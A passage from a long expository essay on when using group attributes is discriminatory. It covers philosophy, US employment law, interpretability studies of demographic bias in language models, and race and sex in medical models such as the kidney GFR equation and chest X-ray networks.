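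This account fits software in one respect, because it doesn't require a bad motive. Hellman (2005), in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*, had already disputed the common view that the decision-maker's intentions determine whether a distinction is wrong. One objection is that social meaning may matter only because of the harm it does or the attitude it reflects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a tourist who utters a slur without knowing what it means. If the word harms nobody and the tourist isn't to blame for not knowing, it is unclear what makes saying it wrong.

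Social meaning also offers little protection against new ways of sorting people. The *Times Higher Education* review of Hellman's book *When is Discrimination Wrong?* gives the hypothetical example of an admissions officer who favours applicants whose names begin with A because they are more likely to get A grades. On Hellman's account, this practice doesn't demean the other applicants because it is too isolated. The reviewer objects that people readily invent new distinctions, which can quickly become cruel. Neural networks also find distinctions that nobody has named, such as combinations of punctuation and emoji. A hiring program could apply such a distinction to thousands of applicants before the distinction acquired any social meaning.

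### Moral encroachment

The accounts above concern how we treat people, but some philosophers think moral considerations also affect what we may believe about them. In a much-discussed example, a guest at a club sees a well-dressed Black man and knows that 91% of the Black men there are staff. A 91% chance of rain would be enough for most of us to believe it will rain. But if the guest concludes that the man is a waiter and he turns out to be a member, the guest seems to have wronged him.

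In *Radical moral encroachment*, Basu (2019) argues that the evidence a belief needs depends on the moral stakes. On this view, a 91% chance of being right may justify a belief about the weather but not about the man in the club, because a false belief about him could also wrong him. The philosopher Bolinger adds that inferences from demographic generalisations concentrate the risk on members of the group. In the club, the mistakes harm the 9% of Black men who are members, perhaps several times an evening, and never harm white members.

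Ordinary decision theory already explains part of this. Suppose *p* is the probability that the man is staff, and mistaking a member for a waiter is *c* times as bad as mistaking a waiter for a member. The guest should treat him as a waiter only if

*p > (1 − p)·c*

With *p* at 0.91, this holds only while *c* is below about 10. If the insult is 20 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the guest would need to be more than 95% sure. This is uncontroversial because it concerns how to act. The distinctive claim of moral encroachment is that the belief itself is unjustified, even if the guest never speaks to the man.

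Gardiner (2018), in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, rejects that claim. Gardiner's example is someone who believes that a woman is probably an administrative assistant because most women at the firm are. The alternative, as summarised in the Journal Entries podcast interview *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), is that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack evidence or involve mistakes in statistical reasoning, not because they are immoral. For instance, if waiters at the club wear a badge and the man has none, the guest has used the wrong statistic. The relevant one is the share of Black men without badges who are staff, which may be close to zero.

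That diagnosis probably covers many real cases, but it doesn't remove the problem. Many people will still object to the inference even if the guest has no other evidence and has made no mistake. A language model can avoid part of this dispute because it can assign a 91% probability without treating the matter as settled, and its developer can require stronger evidence before the model acts on the inference. When it's unclear whether a chatbot's user is a beginner, asking is usually little trouble.

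### The case for accurate generalisation

Nobody can avoid generalising about people. Even a degree is evidence of skill because graduates, as a group, tend to be more skilled. The estimate that lowered the applicant's score by two points is also more accurate on average than one that ignores her group. If an employer gives up that accuracy, it harms someone, perhaps a better-qualified applicant or a customer.

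Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, gives a limited defense of statistical profiling, defined as estimating what individuals will do from the groups to which we can assign them. Hinsch argues that discrimination is wrong when it imposes unreasonable burdens on people, and that the familiar list of forbidden grounds, such as ethnicity and gender, doesn't explain when it is wrong. The test is therefore what happens to the person, not which attribute is used. Using sex to recommend iron imposes almost no burden on the user, while using it to reject a job application imposes a serious one. But applying this test requires deciding which burdens are unreasonable, and that brings back much of the earlier disagreement.

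Bet On It's blog post *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination* offers a blunter defence. The blogger largely agrees with a reader that statistical inference about people is rational and therefore not unethical, though etiquette may sometimes restrain it. Another reader objects that proper inference requires the spread of each group and the probability of each kind of error, as well as the two group averages. This reader adds that what people call statistical discrimination is mostly rules of thumb based on little or no data. The blogger replies that careful actuarial work and prejudice lie on a continuum, and bets that popular stereotypes correlate highly with better statistics.

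Even if that bet is sound, it would have to be justified separately for language models, because they learn associations from what people write, which may differ from how people are. In Robbani's survey experiments, for example, Mistral-7B's answers greatly understated a real difference between age groups. A developer who defends a model's use of race or sex as accurate therefore needs evidence that it is accurate on the task in question. That evidence would answer only the complaint that the generalisation is false. The applicant who lost two points could accept that the averages are correct and still object to being marked down because of them.

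### How employment law ties relevance to purpose

American law sometimes forbids accurate generalisations. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a pension plan that required women to contribute about 15% more than men because women live longer on average. The Court accepted this generalisation but ruled the plan illegal, since many individual women do not outlive the average man. It held that employers may not treat employees as "simply components of a racial, religious, sexual, or national class". Later cases apply this phrase to government, and Eidelson argues that "simply" sets up a false choice in them, because a decision can consider both a person's group and their individual record.

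The statute behind that ruling, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, makes an exception that lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin where the attribute is a "bona fide occupational qualification", a genuine requirement of the job. It must be "reasonably necessary to the normal operation of that particular business or enterprise". The employer therefore has to connect the attribute to what the business does, and a correlation with something the employer wants is not enough.

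In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), an airline that hired only women as cabin attendants argued that passengers preferred them. A federal appeals court rejected the argument because the airline's main function was to transport passengers safely, and employing men would not undermine that. Customers' preferences made race relevant to the restaurant owner's profits, but his reasoning leaves out that a court can define the purpose of a business more narrowly than making money.

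*International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991) concerned a battery manufacturer that barred women from jobs involving lead unless they could prove they were infertile. Lead can harm a fetus, so sex helped predict a real danger. But the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the law lets employers treat men and women differently only when sex affects a worker's ability to do the job, and fertile women could make batteries as well as anyone else. Pregnancy would be highly relevant if the task were giving medical advice about lead.

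Judges who agree on a job's purpose can still disagree about whether an attribute is relevant to it. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed Alabama to exclude women from guard jobs that involved close contact with inmates in its violent men's prisons. The majority reasoned that assaults on women guards would threaten the whole prison's security. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the state should punish the attackers instead of limiting women's jobs. Both sides agreed that guards must keep order, but disagreed about which prison conditions the state could take as given.

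Congress left race out of the exception, so under Title VII an employer can't defend hiring by race as a genuine requirement of any job. Purpose therefore determines relevance only within limits that lawmakers have set for other reasons. Judging relevance by purpose is harder for a general-purpose chatbot. An airline can identify its main function once, but a chatbot's purpose changes with each request. A user may ask about lead exposure in one message and a job application in the next.

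## Whether an association that never reaches the answer is a bias

Fuentes and Mueller count a model as biased if race, gender or income influences its internal estimate of a user's competence, even when its answers stay the same. They wanted to know whether stereotypes are gone from models that pass ordinary bias tests or are still there but no longer show up in the answers.

### The expertise direction

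To locate the internal estimate, they wrote two sets of sentences that mention no profession. Expert sentences resemble "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and novice sentences resemble "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They averaged the activations for each set at a middle layer and subtracted one average from the other:

*e = mean(h for expert sentences) − mean(h for novice sentences)*

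A prompt's expertise score is how far the activation at its last token extends along this direction, where *‖e‖* is the length of *e*:

*E = (h·e) / ‖e‖*

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 3) for experts and (1, −1) for novices. Then *e* is (3, 4), with length 5. The expert average scores 4.8 and the novice average scores −0.2, so the gap between them is also 5. If a question from a woman produces the activation (2, 1) and the same question from a man produces (2, 1.25), their scores are 2 and 2.2.

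GPT-5 wrote the real questions, 100 for each of 20 common American occupations. They ranged from what an apprentice might ask to what someone with 20 years' experience might. Fuentes and Mueller added a sentence about the user's race, gender, income, age or education, with or without a relevant occupation. They gave the prompts to three open chatbots (Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Meta's Llama-3-8B) and collected 10,000 answers from each model for every group.

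They expected a model to write more complex prose for a user it represents as an expert, so they measured each answer's reading level. Their measure averages two standard formulas, one based on sentence and word length and the other on sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. Steering towards expertise raised the reading level and steering away lowered it, though the amounts varied by occupation.

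Reading level misses much of what matters in advice, so a model may treat users differently even if the reading level stays the same. It could give a woman a less ambitious solution in equally complex sentences, or omit an option it would mention to a man. The researchers also stopped each answer at 100 tokens, which often covers little more than an introduction.

### Steering a hiring decision

A second test used 111 résumés for an IT job. The researchers changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked each model to answer yes or no to hiring the candidate. They then steered the models along the expertise direction from the first test.

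| Model | Hired when steered towards expertise | Hired without steering | Hired when steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The direction can clearly affect hiring, although steering Gemma-2-9B towards expertise changed nothing. But the steering was very strong. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers set the steering strength at 5, which means they added 5*e* to the activation, five times the difference between the average expert and the average novice. In the two-number example, this would raise a score by 25, which is 125 times the gap of 0.2 between the woman and the man. Steering this strong could therefore change a decision that the 0.2 gap does not affect.

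Steering Llama-3-8B towards expertise made it hire more people. Without steering, however, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16). Steering along directions for adaptability and collaboration also changed its decisions. Most of the work-related directions that Fuentes and Mueller tested were similar to one another, so the expertise direction may represent something broader, such as general suitability for work.

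### Which group differences survive

The paper mainly claims that race and gender affect the internal score more than they affect the answers. According to the text, Gemma-2-2B gives higher expertise scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while reading levels hardly differ by race or gender. But the caption of the chart showing both measures states that there were no significant differences by gender or race, without limiting this to reading levels. A difference in average scores that isn't statistically significant is poor evidence of a hidden bias.

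The hiring results have a similar problem. Fuentes and Mueller write that the internal signals differ between groups even though hiring rates do not, but their appendix reports no significant group differences in either. In Gemma-2-2B, average expertise scores ranged from 34.91 for white women to 35.07 for white men. The hiring rates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest gap. The model hired 52 of the 111 candidates with Black women's names and 56 of the 111 with Black men's names, and the margin of error on each rate is about nine percentage points.

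Some of the shifts favour disadvantaged groups. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. When prompts combined race and gender, it scored Black and Hispanic women highest and white men considerably lower. This still counts as bias under the researchers' definition, which covers any influence of an irrelevant attribute, but it doesn't fit the idea that training has hidden an ordinary prejudice against these groups. Before instruction tuning, the training that turns a model into a chatbot, Gemma-2-9B didn't score white users as low, so the tuning may have caused part of the shift.

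The evidence for income is better because income affected both measures. All three chatbots wrote somewhat simpler answers for users who said they had a low income. However, income is also the hardest attribute to call irrelevant, because it can be evidence of seniority. And Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users high expertise scores, so a low score can't explain its simpler answers to them.

Age and education also affected the scores. Adults scored above children in all three models, and graduates scored above people who never attended college in all but Gemma-2-2B. The appendix reports further differences by gender and income within particular occupations, but with 20 occupations and three models, some would appear by chance. The study shows that the models have a direction related to competence and that large pushes along it can change their output, but its evidence that they internally rate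 women or racial minorities as less competent is weak.

### A name that leaves the letter unchanged

Van Koevering and Field's sign-off experiment seems to be a cleaner case of a model representing an attribute without using it. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, once in phrasing more common among women and once in phrasing more common among men. The sign-off names were among the most common men's and women's names in the 1990 US census.

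The phrasing of the request affected GPT-4's drafts, but the name did not. In job applications, requests with women's phrasing produced text at a US school grade level of about 13.3, and those with men's phrasing about 13.7, regardless of the name in the letter. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the type of phrasing with up to 98.8% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for the gender of the name.

The researchers conclude that the network encodes the name's gender but doesn't use it to write the draft. The evidence for this is indirect, because the probes read Llama's activations but GPT-4 wrote the drafts. Neither model has been shown both to encode the gender and to write drafts without using it. Replacing Llama's activations for one kind of phrasing with those for the other changed its predictions, but the researchers didn't try this with names.

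The probes for phrasing and gender were most accurate in the same layer, so the paper suggests that models may treat phrasing as a proxy for gender. But two kinds of information can share a layer and have separate directions, and the paper describes these two as "largely orthogonal". The model may simply respond to hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of". Some of the effect could also come from awkward rewriting, since human raters gave the prompts in women's phrasing 3.35 out of 5 for realism and those in men's phrasing 4.33.

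Despite these doubts, the experiment suggests that a developer looking for latent gender bias could remove the representation produced by the name without changing the drafts.

### When associations reach decisions

Researchers call a bias intrinsic if it lies in a model's representations and extrinsic if it appears in the tasks people use the model for. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) notes that the two don't always correlate, which has led some researchers to doubt that intrinsic measures are worthwhile. The older evidence may not apply to current chatbots. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that early studies represented each word as a fixed list of numbers and used tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to.

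*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models and found that a model's association of surnames with social status did not reliably predict whether surnames affected its decisions. The test used Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated in Santiago's elite neighbourhoods. For each surname, the models divided 100 points between levels of social status, based on the likely prestige of the person's university and type of school. The models also scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed.

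Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high status than common ones, but scored the same candidates 0.01 points lower when they had an elite surname. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gaps were 54 points and 0.05 points. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Models with stronger associations didn't reliably make more biased decisions, although eight models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely.

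The study measured these associations through answers to a direct question, not through activations, so it addresses only part of the dispute. It also supplied four kinds of relevant evidence about the candidates, so a surname could add little. Even without explicit weights for that evidence, elite names gained no reliable advantage.

The results look different when the model has to choose between people and knows little about them. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 that had been trained to follow human preferences. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. But when asked which of two workshops Julia and Ben should each lead, one on weddings and one on management, it tended to give management to Ben. It made fewer biased decisions when asked about one person at a time. When asked whether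 a female student should study science, it said yes 91% of the time.

Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 match words such as "office" and "wedding" to men's and women's names before making a decision. A one-point increase in the word-matching bias, on a scale from −1 to 1, multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. Word matching predicted the decisions better than embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate OpenAI model produces for a text. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices may have influenced its decisions.

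In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) report a much closer relationship. In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, four open models tended to link "he" and "she" with stereotypical occupations. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between bias in the models' word probabilities and bias in their answers to multiple-choice questions about the same sentences was at least 0.94.

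The correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that the pattern holds when the format changes, but both measures come from outputs on the same sentences. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the bias, since it would be 1 even if the second format halved every occupation's bias. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the model answered multiple-choice questions. The 0.94 therefore doesn't show that a stereotype found in activations will affect a hiring decision by the same amount.

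### The case for calling it bias

Suppose a model consistently gives women lower expertise scores but answers every test question the same way for women and men. One reason to call the model biased anyway is that no test covers every use. A company might adapt the model to rank job applicants, and the new training could make the ranking depend on the expertise score. Fuentes and Mueller point out that adversarial prompts and further training can bring back behaviour that developers had trained a model not to show. They didn't test whether this happens with the expertise direction, but it's a reasonable concern.

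Bias can also be a disposition. An interviewer who would reject the woman whenever a man and a woman seemed equally qualified is biased even in a month when no such pair applies. On this view, a low internal score for women can be a fault before it affects anyone, and finding it early lets developers try to prevent harm. GPT-4's behaviour with Julia and Ben shows that ordinary tests can miss such a disposition.

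But to call an association a disposition, we have to say in what circumstances it would show. The interviewer's disposition would show in a choice between two equal candidates, one of them a woman. If the circumstances include any change a researcher could make to a model's activations, almost any representation of sex will count as a bias. In the toy model of the iron question, a strong enough push along the direction for sex disrupted an answer about linked lists that sex never affected in ordinary use. The charge of bias is therefore convincing only if someone can name a plausible task in which the association would change the answer.

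### The case against

A model also needs to represent stereotypes in order to explain why a job advertisement might put women off, or to recognise a racist joke. Bai and colleagues say they don't necessarily want a model with no implicit bias, because it might be unable to detect stereotypes. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found neurons associated with racial groups in all three open models they studied. They similarly argue that the problem lies in how a model uses these representations, not in their presence. They add that a model can reuse the same neurons where race is irrelevant, which is the risk that worries those who consider the association itself a bias. In one of the models, the more active of two groups of neurons had less influence on the answers.

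Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, go further and argue that representing race can reduce bias. They compared Llama 3 models before and after alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment cut agreement with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and other negative ideas from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model had to match "black" and "white" to good and bad words, the share of responses linking "black" to the bad words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

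In a smaller version, the researchers found that the aligned model represented "black" and "white" in these matching tasks mainly as colours. When they replaced the activations for the two words with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, where 50% would mean no preference. They argue that the model's safety training takes effect only when the model represents the subject as race.

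The experiment shows that adding a representation of race can make an output less biased. It is weaker evidence that alignment increases racial bias, because the larger model gave nearly the same responses when the prompt stated that the words were colours. The model may have been associating black with darkness or mourning. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, only 38.5% of responses were biased.

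The argument from knowledge covers a model representing that many people think women are worse programmers, but not a model representing the woman who is asking as a worse programmer. A model needs to represent the stereotype to recognise sexism, but it has no use for a lower estimate of her ability when she has said she is a developer. If Fuentes and Mueller's score measured only that estimate and reliably differed by gender, general knowledge would not excuse the difference. But a projection onto one direction doesn't separate the estimate from the stereotype, because a sentence about the user's gender might activate the stereotype without changing the estimate.

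A more informative experiment would change the activation only as much as the user's stated gender does. In the two-number example, a researcher would raise the woman's score from 2 to 2.2, not to 27, and check whether the advice changed. If it did, the association would be able to affect the answer, and the remaining question would be whether that effect is acceptable. If it didn't, the model would be shown to be free of this effect only on the tasks tested. A developer who planned to use the model for hiring would still need to repeat the experiment with pairs of similar candidates, where a small difference is most likely to decide the outcome.

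## Race, sex and age in medical models

In medicine, an attribute can be a cause of disease, a stand-in for unequal care, or irrelevant. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a model that ignored sex would estimate the risk badly. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) notes that doctors are less likely to offer pain medication to Black patients than to white patients in comparable pain. A model trained on past prescriptions could therefore learn to withhold it from Black patients. Race is irrelevant to whether an X-ray shows a broken wrist.

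### The kidney equation

One widely used medical formula included race openly, so nobody needed a probe to find it. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. A GFR that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI (2021 update)* gives the 2009 equation:

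*GFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]*

*S* is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and *κ* is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent *α* matters only when creatinine is below *κ*. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5, *S/κ* is 1.67, so the first bracket equals 1 and the estimate is 141 × 0.539 × 0.704, or about 54. If he is Black, the last factor raises it to 62. The same blood test would therefore put him on the healthy side of the line only if he were Black.

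Researchers included race for a statistical reason. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* explains that they fitted the equation to 8,254 people whose GFR they had also measured directly. The multiplier reflects that Black participants had a GFR about 16% higher than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. It is similar in form to the five points a university adds for group A in the test-score example, because both correct a measurement that reads differently in different groups.

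Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that the multiplier may have led doctors to misclassify kidney disease (*Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease*). A higher estimate of kidney function makes a patient look healthier, so it can delay a diagnosis. The multiplier also raises the estimate by the same 16% for everyone recorded as Black, although that figure is only an average.

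In July 2020, two American kidney organisations formed a task force, which compared the alternatives for ten months. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, its six criteria included accuracy against measured GFR and the consequences for care. It recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a version of the equation that researchers had refitted without race. The National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* gives it as

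*GFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]*

For the same man, this is 142 × 0.542 × 0.733, or 56, whatever his race. *Cystatin C* reports that the federation of European laboratories supports a third option, the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients.

| Equation | Estimate if he is Black | Estimate if he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 62 | 54 |
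| 2021, refitted without race | 56 | 56 |
| 2009, without the race multiplier | 54 | 54 |

If the man is Black, the 2021 change lowers his estimated GFR from 62 to 56. He may now get a diagnosis, earlier treatment, and lower doses of drugs that the kidneys clear. *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race* (2021) reports that the new creatinine equations raised the estimated prevalence of kidney disease among Black adults.

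Removing race from the equation for estimating glomerular filtration rate (GFR) made it somewhat less accurate. The 2021 equation tends to underestimate GFR slightly in Black patients and overestimate it in others. *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, from the US government's kidney institute (NIDDK), describes the bias as small and acceptable for routine decisions. However, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease and found larger errors when race was left out. Other known influences on creatinine did not explain these errors, according to the review *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*.

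Measuring cystatin C, a blood protein that also indicates kidney function, removes most of the dilemma. Equations based on it can leave out race and still be about as accurate for Black patients as for others. Equations that combine it with creatinine are more accurate than those that use either alone. Better measurement also helped in the admissions example, where the deduction for an applicant's group shrank as the test became more reliable.

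The 2021 equation still uses sex. A 50-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.5 gets an estimate of 42, which is 14 lower than the estimate for a man of the same age with the same creatinine. Sex and race both improved the predictions, so predictive value can't explain why the task force kept one and dropped the other.

### Race in X-rays

Neural networks that read medical images have no visible multiplier, and they can detect a patient's race without being given it as an input. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The usual measure for such predictions is the AUC, which here is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who isn't Black. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gets 1.

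In the preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), neural networks predicted patients' race from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99. The AUC stayed at 0.96 or above for patients from other hospitals. It was 0.91 for X-rays of hands and 0.84 for mammograms. Radiologists can't normally tell a patient's race from such images.

The researchers looked for a simple explanation of how the models predicted race from medical images, but didn't find one. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and the diseases on a patient's record with 0.57 to 0.61. After the researchers removed information about bone density from the X-rays, the models still predicted race with an AUC of at least 0.94.

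They then took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. This probe had an AUC of 0.86. Banerjee and colleagues wrote that the ability to predict race is not in itself the important issue. They worried that a network could use race to misdiagnose Black patients and that radiologists looking at the same images would never notice.

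Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argued that being able to read race from a network's activations with a probe is not evidence that the network uses race to diagnose disease. Suppose a network's last activation has two numbers, and the network diagnoses disease from their sum. Patients with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both get a disease score of 4. If race matches the difference between the numbers, which is 2 for one patient and −2 for the other, a probe can read race perfectly. But race doesn't affect the diagnosis, because the network uses the two numbers only through their sum.

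Glocker and colleagues also ran the probe on networks that could not have learned about race from diagnosing a mixed group of patients. On one collection of X-rays, CheXpert, they obtained these results for identifying Black patients:

| Network under the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.78 |
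| Random weights, no training | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs was not trained on X-rays, but the probe predicted race from it as well as from the disease detector. The probe's success therefore shows that X-rays contain information about race and that many networks preserve it. Garg's word counter matched the accuracy of probes on chatbots without using a model's activations, which raises a similar doubt about those probes.

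Unequal results between racial groups do not prove that a model is biased. Among patients who had some abnormality, Glocker and colleagues' disease detector wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. When the researchers resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, both figures were 20%. But even after resampling, among patients with fluid around the lungs, the detector found it in 72% of Black patients and 78% of white patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that race caused this gap, but they warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

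### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, proposed a more direct experiment. They mostly studied age, which is a hard case because older people are more likely to have many diseases, so they did not treat every use of age as a shortcut. They defined an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. The test has four steps.

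1. Train a network to detect a condition, such as fluid around the lungs. Then freeze it and train a probe to predict age from its last activation. The probe's average error was 11.9 years, between the 6.4 years of a network trained only to predict age and the 13.6 years of always guessing the average age.
2. Measure unfairness as *s = (|b₁| + |b₀|)/2*. Here *b₁* is how much the log odds of a positive result change with each year of age among patients who have the condition, and *b₀* is the same for patients who don't. An *s* of 0.01 means that the odds change by about 10.5% per decade, because *e^(10 × 0.01)* is 1.105.
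3. Retrain the network with a second output that predicts age. Multiplying that output's training signal by a positive number makes the network represent age more strongly, and a negative number makes it represent age more weakly. Brown and colleagues used 25 multipliers and trained five networks with each.
4. Check whether networks that represent age more strongly are also less fair. If they are, the test counts this as shortcut learning.

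To see whether the test worked, the researchers made two altered versions of the training data. In one, they dropped patients until those with fluid around the lungs were on average 11.2 years older than those without. In the other, they matched the ages. If age is a shortcut, unfairness should fall as the error in predicting age rises, giving a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.67 in the biased data, −0.22 in the original data, and not significantly different from zero in the matched data.

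The comparison also shows that probing a network for age reveals little about its fairness. Among networks that represented age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the odds of a positive result changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on the matched data and 47% in those trained on the biased data.

Brown and colleagues found a shortcut for race too. Among networks that detected an enlarged heart, those that represented race more strongly were less fair, and some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other skin conditions. The network that detected acne represented age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, but changing how strongly it represented age had no significant effect on fairness. Acne may look different in older people, or the training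 data may have contained too few of them.

That contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the correlation was −0.18 for acne and −0.22 for the original lung data, and only the second was statistically significant. In the lung data, weakening age also made the network less accurate, so it isn't clear that age was a shortcut there even by the researchers' own definition. Because the test retrains the network many times, it can show that a training method tends to produce shortcuts, but not how much a particular hospital's network relies on one.

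### Which attributes a diagnosis depends on

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared many attributes. They ran 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital through six frozen image networks that had not been trained on them, then trained simple classifiers on the networks' activations to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia. Next, they removed from the activations whatever a linear formula could predict from one attribute, retrained the classifiers and measured how far the AUC fell.

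| Attribute | AUC of a probe for it | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The classifiers depended least on the attribute that a probe could read most easily. They depended most on heart failure, because it causes changes that the classifiers were meant to detect, such as fluid in the lungs. Across 24 attributes, the strength of the link between an attribute and a finding in patients' records explained about half of the variation in how much the classifiers depended on that attribute. How well a probe could read the attribute explained almost none of the remaining variation.

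Removing race also barely improved fairness. The average gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups fell from 0.071 to 0.070. When the researchers removed heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), the gap widened to 0.079 because the classifiers lost useful evidence. Some of the original gap may be due to chance, because it compares the best and worst groups for each finding and some groups were small. Averaged over all findings, the four groups' AUCs ranged from 0.752 to 0.767.

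These results are good evidence against the assumption that a readable attribute must be driving the diagnosis, but weaker evidence that race plays no part. A more flexible probe could still read race after the removal, with an AUC of 0.91, and a retrained classifier may use correlated information instead. Kim and colleagues also kept the image networks frozen, while Brown and colleagues trained theirs for each disease, which gives a network more opportunity to learn a shortcut.

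### Changing a patient's gender or race inside a language model

Language models can exaggerate real differences in how common a disease is among demographic groups. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B, a small open model, to describe imaginary patients with multiple sclerosis. It described 94% of them as women, although the true share in the United States is about 76%. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it described 69% of the patients as Black, compared with about 38% in reality.

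To find where the model stores gender, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, a method called activation patching. They replaced the activation at the end of the disease's name with the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male". This worked best in layer 18, near the middle of the model. At its original strength, the patch did not reliably change the patient's gender, but at double strength it made every patient male. An activation from a prompt about prostate cancer did the same, and it also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries.

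Patches for race in both early and middle layers had some effect, but none worked as well as the patch for gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that the model spreads information about race more widely.

Ahsan and colleagues then took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed gender, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with a female patch than with a male one, and 8.25 points more often with a Black patch than with a white one. Both figures varied considerably with the wording of the question.

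When the prompt stated the attribute, the differences were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. Patching race thus had almost twice the effect of stating it, so the patch may exaggerate the effect of race in ordinary use.

Patching can't show whether these differences reflect bias, that is, whether the model gives group statistics too much weight. The researchers cite studies in which depression was more common among women and Black adults, and a doctor with little other information might reasonably take that into account. But the notes describe each patient in detail, and diagnosis rates partly reflect whom doctors choose to examine.

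### Sparse autoencoders

A direction in a model's activations may mix several concepts. Sparse autoencoders, the "SAEs" in the title of Ahsan and Wallace's study, try to separate them. They rewrite an activation *h* as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

*h ≈ Wz + b*

Here *z* lists how active each feature is, and each column of *W* is the direction that one feature adds to the activation. The autoencoders that Ahsan and Wallace used have about 16,000 features, each of which ideally stands for one understandable concept. The standard labels for these features could mislead in a hospital. For example, one feature labeled as being about vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements.

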